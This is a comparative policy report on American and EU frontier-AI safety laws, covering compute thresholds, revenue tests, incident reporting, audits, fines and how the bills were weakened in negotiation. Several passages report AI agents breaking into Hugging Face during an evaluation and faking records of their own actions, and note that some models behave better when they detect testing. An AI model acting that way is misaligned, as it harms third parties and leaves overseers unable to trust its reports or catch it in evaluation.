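Most of the approaches legislators have tried appear in six laws and bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act with amendments in December 2025. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third state law built on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois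 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

### Estimating training compute

The American texts all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

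training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters used are counted.

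Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the American threshold. With 36 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.08 × 10^26, just above the threshold. The statutes also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. The model trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 operations on those stages. Both versions are far above the European threshold, which a model of this size passes after about 3.3 trillion tokens.

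A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100. That costs roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Drafters like compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. But it is a poor proxy for danger, and it gets worse as training gets cheaper. If training becomes five times more efficient each year, which is close to Ball's figure, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using 2 × 10^25 after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, which is below even the European threshold. Cheaper training also means that a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms, as Ball warned.

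The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with only half of this problem, because Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds to exempt smaller firms, but only Congress could lower them to cover cheap and dangerous models. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can amend its threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.

Reasoning at run time weakens the measure further. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes ten million tokens while working on a problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, one fifty-millionth of the American threshold. That extra computing may let it solve problems that a larger model cannot answer straight away. The American definitions count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computing it does when customers use it.

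Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, can also keep a capable model below the threshold for coverage. The bill that New York's legislature first passed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to Willkie (2025), but the amended law has no such clause.

### Why drafters added revenue lines

A compute threshold alone would put the same duties on Google and a well-funded university lab. SB 1047 dealt with this by also requiring a training cost above $100 million. The three state laws now in force or about to take effect instead reserve their heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York switched to this test from one based on compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Officials can check revenue against a company's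 accounts more easily than they can check a claim about training tokens, and a company of that size can afford a compliance department.

Revenue has little to do with risk, though. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A lab like that could train a very dangerous model, and none of the three state laws would require it to publish a safety framework.

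The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 had the same gap because it used the same $500 million line. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the draft would cover. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July adds spending thresholds. A "large" developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. This is a better test, since a well-funded start-up can no longer avoid the heavier duties by keeping its annual revenue below $500 million. But a developer must still meet both the earnings and spending thresholds, so a lab that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

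The June draft would have had licensed auditors check every large developer's compliance with its safety plan every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill requires large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, by auditors who need no licence. It keeps the six-monthly licensed reviews for very large developers and gives those reviewers the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. The bill also keeps the draft's definition of catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and its top fine of $1 million per violation per day. It drops the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists as Section 113 of the draft, and the three-year expiry date for the audit and transparency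 rules.

### Defining the harm and the reportable incident

The current American texts use the same figures for catastrophic risk. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act adds help with cyber weapons. All these definitions exclude information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage. EU law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, security and fundamental rights, and it sets no casualty figure.

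A damage threshold of $1 billion per incident makes a law predictable, but it excludes harm that builds up gradually. A model that helped thousands of criminals steal $1 million each would probably never meet the threshold, because no single incident would come near $1 billion.

The definition of a reportable incident may matter more, because governments will see many small failures before a catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, as does California's rule. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control.

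By that wording, the three state laws might not have required OpenAI to report an incident like its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody is known to have been hurt. All three also have a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, and some of the agents had faked records of their own actions. But that clause applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it did. If legislators want early warnings, the federal wording is clearly better.

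A short deadline would not have helped much in that case, because OpenAI took about a week to find out what its agents had done. The 72-hour clock in New York and Illinois starts only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred or, in New York, has determined that one occurred.

| Law | Threshold | Harm it targets | Incident report due | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
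|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100M in training cost | Mass casualties, or at least $500M in damage | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26; heavier duties above $500M annual revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1B in damage | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None | $1M per violation |
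| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | $1M, then $3M per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly from 2028 | $1M, then $3M per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Over 10^26; heavier duties above $50M revenue and from $1B AI spending over 36 months; heaviest above $5B and from $10B | Same figures as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly, plus licensed reviews at least every six months for "very large" developers | $1M per violation per day; $10M per day for defying an emergency order |
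| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can add other models | Systemic risk, with no figure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | No yearly audit; developers must test models, and officials may | €15M or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million in New York or Illinois equals less than half an hour of sales. The same developer could owe $100 million under the FRONTIER Act for a violation that lasted 100 days, and up to $600 million under EU law. The state fines are probably too small to change its behaviour, although a lawsuit by an attorney general could embarrass it.

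The main fines in the three state laws apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers of any size.

### One company under all six laws

Suppose a company called Larch has trained the larger model from the earlier example, with 1.08 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. It earned $300 million last year and $450 million over the past three years, during which it spent $2.5 billion on AI development. It sells the model in America and Europe.

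If SB 1047 had become law, it would have covered Larch in full. The company would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly audit. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum fine would have been $15 million for a first serious violation and $45 million for a later one.

Because Larch's revenue was under $500 million, it is a frontier developer but not a large one in California, New York and Illinois. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. It does not need a safety framework or an audit. The June federal draft would not have applied its main duties to Larch, for the same reason.

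Under the July bill, Larch would count as a large developer because it earned more than $50 million and spent more than $1 billion. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the Commerce Department and submit a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. It is too small to be subject to the licensed reviews.

The EU would presume that Larch's model poses systemic risk. The company would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larch it would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of its revenue is $9 million.

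If Larch doubled its revenue to $600 million, it would become a large developer in all three states the following year, even if its model did not change. If it had stopped training at 30 trillion tokens, the model would have been nearly as capable and the EU would still have covered it, but none of the American texts would have applied.

### What speaks for each duty, and how each fails

The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Trahan told Hendrix that she puts transparency and auditing first because legislators can take up many other policies once they can see what developers are doing. New York's legislature argued more modestly in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some gave too little information or gave it inconsistently. A duty to publish is a small burden on such companies, and it lets an attorney general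 sue them if they break their own promises.

Disclosure works badly, however, when a company writes the standard by which the state will judge it. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to be vague. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas Illinois requires only a description of how they approach it. In both states, a company can weaken its framework shortly before releasing a model, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact trade secrets and security information. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework.

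Audits are supposed to catch companies whose conduct doesn't match their published plans. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI has also endorsed a federal audit requirement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

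This support may have come easily because the Illinois audit requires little. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, most of which concern the developer's own framework, so a company can pass by following a weak plan. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois act bans financial interests on either side and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, approved misleading accounts for years despite having professional standards to follow. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI safety.

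Reviews by licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would go further and test whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of verification and campaigns for it, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute, and that officials can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves poor. Fathom describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, but that accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing a licence, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without immunity, perhaps nobody would take the job, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier.

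The standard itself is a bigger difficulty. Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 0.5%. Nobody can currently estimate such a chance well enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and developers would have an incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

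Pre-release testing can find a danger while the developer can still act on it, which matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall them. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit their advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department before release. The state laws are much weaker. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a release, so it can publish a worrying assessment and release the model on the same day. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the version New York's legislature first passed banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban.

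Even a strict test can miss dangers. Testers may lack the time or skill to bring out a model's full abilities, and some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

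Supporters of liability would rather let victims sue. They argue that a developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes will look for precautions that no official has thought of, and that legislators would not need to understand the technology. In 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability law. The state frontier laws give individuals no new right to sue, though those in New York and Illinois leave existing legal duties in place.

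Liability is least useful for the disasters these laws are meant to prevent. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims might also struggle to prove that a model, and not the criminal who used it, caused their losses. Legislators can weaken liability further by protecting developers that publish safety documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would excuse even a careless developer from liability for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

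Licensing is the strongest of these tools, because officials could refuse permission before anyone is hurt, as they do with nuclear plants. Altman asked for it in 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley built their framework around it. There are three serious objections: officials would need to judge systems that their own developers don't fully understand, delays would keep patients and businesses waiting for any benefits of a new model, and incumbents could use the licence to keep rivals out, as Stigler's theory predicts. None of the six texts requires a licence to train or release a model. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid large developers to operate frontier models without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but they don't let officials reject a complete filing because the model looks dangerous.

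The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by renewable final orders of 90 days. Anyone who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. This would give a political appointee a great deal of power, which he or she might use against a company that had annoyed the president. The bill limits that danger by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

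Fathom worries instead that the government could do too little before a catastrophe is imminent. If a verifier found a serious weakness that posed no immediate danger, it could recommend a correction, and the company would have to answer in writing within 14 days. The verifier could then call the answer inadequate in a written opinion, which the company would have to send to the Commerce Department. But the bill sets no fine for not following the recommendation.

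## Negotiating a state bill from first draft to signature

The three state laws are milder than SB 1047, the bill that came before them, and most of the softening happened between a first draft and a governor's signature. Much of it can be traced through company letters, committee staff's explanations of their amendments, and the dated versions of each bill. These records often show who asked for a change, but seldom why a legislator agreed to it.

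### What Anthropic asked for in 2024, and what it got

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to write safety guidance and oversee developers. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sought large penalties before anyone had been hurt. Some early amendments made the bill stricter. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting an exemption for models that developers had judged incapable of serious harm.

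On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to penalizing developers before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when staff first applied it to a product. Under Anthropic's alternative, each developer of a model costing over $100 million would publish a safety plan of its own design. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about its plan or created an imminent danger.

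If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, but that a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with those amendments and with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

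| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but an existing agency took over its main powers | No such regulator |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly done; the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and broken plans |
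| Make the quality of the safety plan count in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Done | No liability clause |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing | Done | No such rules |
| Remove customer checks by computing providers | Not done | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not done | Done |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Lighter duties only | Done |

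Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's amendments, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. This is unusually good evidence of influence because Wiener controlled the text, but it doesn't explain every change in the table. Calvin credited start-ups and larger companies in general with the end of the pricing rules, and unnamed stakeholders with the end of the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic's letter shows only that the company was among those who asked for these two changes.

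In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. One of its remaining worries was that the amendments let a state agency issue binding rules for auditors.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks belonged in Washington. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. In a letter of 19 August posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members acknowledged the new flexibility but still saw substantial problems in the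 bill's basic design. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, unexpectedly supported the bill, calling the decision a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024).

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill's supporters were five short in the Assembly.

### Newsom's veto and the working group

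Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not say that California should leave the subject to Congress, but he wanted rules based on better evidence.

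Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold and applied its main duties to an even narrower group of companies. His objection about size applies to that law at least as strongly. One could argue in his defense that a mistake about which firms to cover does less damage when the duties are light. But the objection alone does not explain the veto well.

There are other explanations for the veto, but they are hard to prove. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered their opposition. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The risk of losing so many firms gives a governor reason to be careful even without lobbying.

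Newsom then asked Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (National Law Review, 2025) called the final report's approach "trust but verify".

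In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wanted legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They argued for public disclosure by pointing to the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. They recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. They also favoured independent evaluation and protection for employees who report a danger, even when no law has been broken.

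They did not want any single threshold to determine coverage, and they warned specifically against tests based on a company's size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had shown that a firm with modest resources could build an influential model. They also wanted officials to be able to replace the measures altogether as the technology changed.

### What SB 53 kept, and what it lost in September

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. He added the safety and disclosure rules in July, after the working group reported. The Assembly's privacy committee then strengthened the bill by requiring independent audits, over the industry's objections (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). By late August, Wiener was negotiating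 with those opponents and trying to win over Newsom (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom*, 2025).

The bargain appeared in amendments dated 5 September, a week before the session ended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology may now only recommend changes to the legislature. Contractors, including those a developer hires to test or audit its models,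 lost whistleblower protection.

Legislators also restricted some categories of reportable incident to cases that actually cause harm, a less conspicuous change that may have mattered more. This wording might have excused OpenAI from reporting the Hugging Face break-in.

The September amendments also added requirements that large developers review their safety frameworks every year and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The final law kept SB 1047's central idea of a written safety plan, along with incident reports, CalCompute and some whistleblower protection. It added a public report on each new model and a channel for anyone to report an incident. It left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

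The legislature's own staff wrote the committee's phrase about opposition concerns, so it is strong evidence that industry pressure affected the text, but it doesn't show which opponent asked for which change. The same document reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, written after most of the concessions. The groups still wanted three things that the final law doesn't grant: 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, more time to investigate incidents, and the right to withhold secrets without explaining why.

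The trade groups also complained that SB 53 left out small developers with dangerous models, and quoted the working group in support. Yet Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the technology industry was partly responsible for the lighter duties on developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Companies may have wanted different things. The trade groups' request to cover small rivals resembles what Stigler would expect from incumbents, except that they also wanted weaker duties for everyone else.

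Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). It told legislators that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and warned that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic had its support on record before the vote and plausibly stood to gain commercially, since its rivals would have to keep up practices it was already paying for. That meets the test for one of Yandle's bootleggers, but a company sincerely worried about safety would have done the same.

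The removal of the audit requirement is the best candidate for capture in the California record. Much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require is available: the drafts have dates, the industry had objected to audits in July, and committee staff tied the removal to opposition. Critics can also use the working group's support for independent evaluation as an outside standard of the public interest. However, Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and he might have given up the audit for that reason alone. The removal is a documented concession to opponents, but it can't be shown to be capture until someone publishes what Newsom's staff asked for.

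### How New York changed a bill after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, then spent about six months learning what the governor would accept.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, whereas a California governor who dislikes part of an ordinary bill can only sign it or veto it and hope for a better one next year. The New York governor's time to decide starts only when the legislature delivers the bill to her, and legislators usually deliver many of the bills they pass in June over the rest of the year. Before then, she can tell the sponsors that she will veto a bill unless they agree to changes. If they agree, she signs the original text, and the legislature passes a second bill in the new year that amends it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes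 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes these "chapter amendments", which range from technical corrections to substantial changes.

No court would enforce such a promise. Legislators keep it because they will need the governor's signature on other bills, and because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The sponsors have some leverage too, since a governor may not want to explain to voters why she vetoed a popular safety bill.

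Kathy Hochul used the procedure to replace nearly the whole RAISE Act. City & State (2025) reported that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to the version of the same reporting published by Route Fifty as *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York got a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and a new office in its Department of Financial Services. But the final version cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. It also dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

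Hochul signed the original text on 19 December 2025, but objected in her signing memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the promised rewrite on 6 January, and she later signed that as well. For a few months, nobody intended to apply the statute on the books. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) advised companies to prepare for the agreed amendments rather than the law as enacted.

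Hochul's request clearly caused the changes in this case, because she wrote that she was signing on the basis of the agreement. Her reasons for wanting California's wording are less clear. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that she proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies had lobbied her. That sequence is consistent with industry influence, but she may also have simply wanted companies to face similar rules in two large states. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) noted that she signed eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. By then, a law that closely resembled an existing one may have looked easier to defend.

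Concessions made in California spread to New York. In 2025, the San Francisco Public Press could still contrast California's $1 million fines with New York's $30 million. Once one state has compromised, the governor of the next may refuse to sign anything stronger.

### Why Illinois went further

Illinois departed from that pattern. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, started from the California and New York laws and added a requirement for yearly independent audits, which Latham & Watkins found in neither law. Their bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

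OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet, one of the trade groups that had opposed SB 53 unless California amended it, fought the audit. Its representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech replied that legislators had looked into this and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the work. Because few standards exist, his answer is better evidence that firms would accept the work than that they could do it well.

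Amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit must include and how to protect company secrets. According to CBS News, these changes addressed the concerns of Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Legislators also delayed some duties from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act. CBS News did not report who had asked for either of these changes.

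Conditions in Illinois were more favorable to an audit than they had been in California, which gave up its own eight months earlier. Developers already faced similar rules in two states, so the audit was the main new cost. Didech could also cite Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as evidence that the risks were real. He and Pritzker had fewer AI companies in their state to worry about than Newsom did. The Hugging Face break-in can't have influenced the bill, since it began five days after the signing.

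OpenAI's change of position probably mattered most. It had opposed SB 1047 but called the Illinois bill one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country. On the day the House voted, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the rules of all three states, which it said were "beginning to create a de facto national framework" (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). A company that fears fifty different laws has good reason to accept an audit if other states will then copy the same text, and it also helped that this audit was undemanding.

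Legislators shared the national ambition. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported their estimate that the three states have about 20% of the American population but 40% of its AI market. Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who were "captive to special interests". The charge was awkward because two of the largest developers had endorsed the bill he was signing, and Anthropic's representatives were at the signing. The vote also doesn't look like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, in which the companies a law would burden fight it.

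### A workable compromise or a dilution

People who defend these laws as a compromise can point out that sixteen companies had already committed, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic told Newsom that summer that some companies still had no framework, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public. The state laws address all three problems at moderate cost. Another benefit, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, is that a published safety policy could later help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, even though SB 53 creates no new liability. Newsom vetoed the stronger 2024 bill, so it gave the public no protection.

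Critics answer that legislators kept the duties companies didn't mind and removed those that might have changed their behaviour. Transformer observed that without audits, California would depend almost entirely on insiders to reveal that a company had broken its promises, and legislators had just taken protection away from some of those insiders.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from Anthropic. In August 2024 it warned that with transparency rules alone, companies might declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval, so it wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. In 2025 it supported SB 53, which has no such liability. Developers now face a fine for breaking their own plans, but none of the three states requires those plans to be adequate.

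The critics are right that the text was weakened, since the dated drafts show one strong duty after another disappearing. But the defenders have a good case that this was necessary, because nobody has shown that Newsom or Hochul would have signed anything much stronger. Illinois weakens that case a little. California's legislators gave up an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and within a year the two best-known developers were backing one in Illinois that starts in 2028. At least those two could evidently accept audits, so California may have conceded more than it had to. Even if it did, the result would be at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public is still better off with the law than without it.

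### Signs to check in any bill

Most legislatures publish each version of a bill, and many also publish staff analyses. The most useful comparison is usually between the last version before the final round of bargaining and the version that passed. For California's SB 53, those are the July and September drafts. In New York, the comparison has to wait for the chapter amendments, which may change the text after the governor signs it.

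Late changes to definitions deserve the most attention, because they can cancel a duty while leaving its wording in place. The July draft of SB 53 and the final law both require incident reports, and a summary could describe that duty in the same words for each, but under the final definition some incidents no longer count unless someone is hurt. The lateness of a change is also a warning sign, because California requires a bill to be in print for only 72 hours before its final vote, which is enough time to read it but not to organise against it. Committee staff cautioned that some groups listed as supporting or opposing SB 53 might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the September amendments.

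A lower penalty is easier to spot than other changes to a bill, but it can matter less than it seems. The largest developers take in $10 million within hours, so cutting a fine from $10 million to $1 million may make little difference to them. It helps to compare a fine with the company's income as well as with the earlier draft. If the original fine was too small to deter anyone, losing an audit requirement or an official's power to update the rules is more serious.

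A dropped liability clause is harder to notice, because the final text may not mention liability at all. SB 1047 would have let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a disaster. SB 53 has no such provision, so only someone who had read the earlier bill would know that California had given it up. A sponsor may have good reasons to drop such a clause, for example that existing law already lets victims sue, and should be able to state them.

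Each duty in a bill can have its own start date, so each date needs checking. Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine dates the whistleblower rules to 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates them to 2028. A delay can be sensible, since auditors need time to develop methods and companies need time to hire auditors, but it also gives opponents more sessions in which to repeal a duty before anyone has had to comply with it. AI can also change a lot during a delay. If Ball is right that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, it will be about thirty times cheaper when the Illinois audit requirement starts than when Pritzker signed the bill eighteen months earlier.

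## Acting by executive order and voluntary agreement

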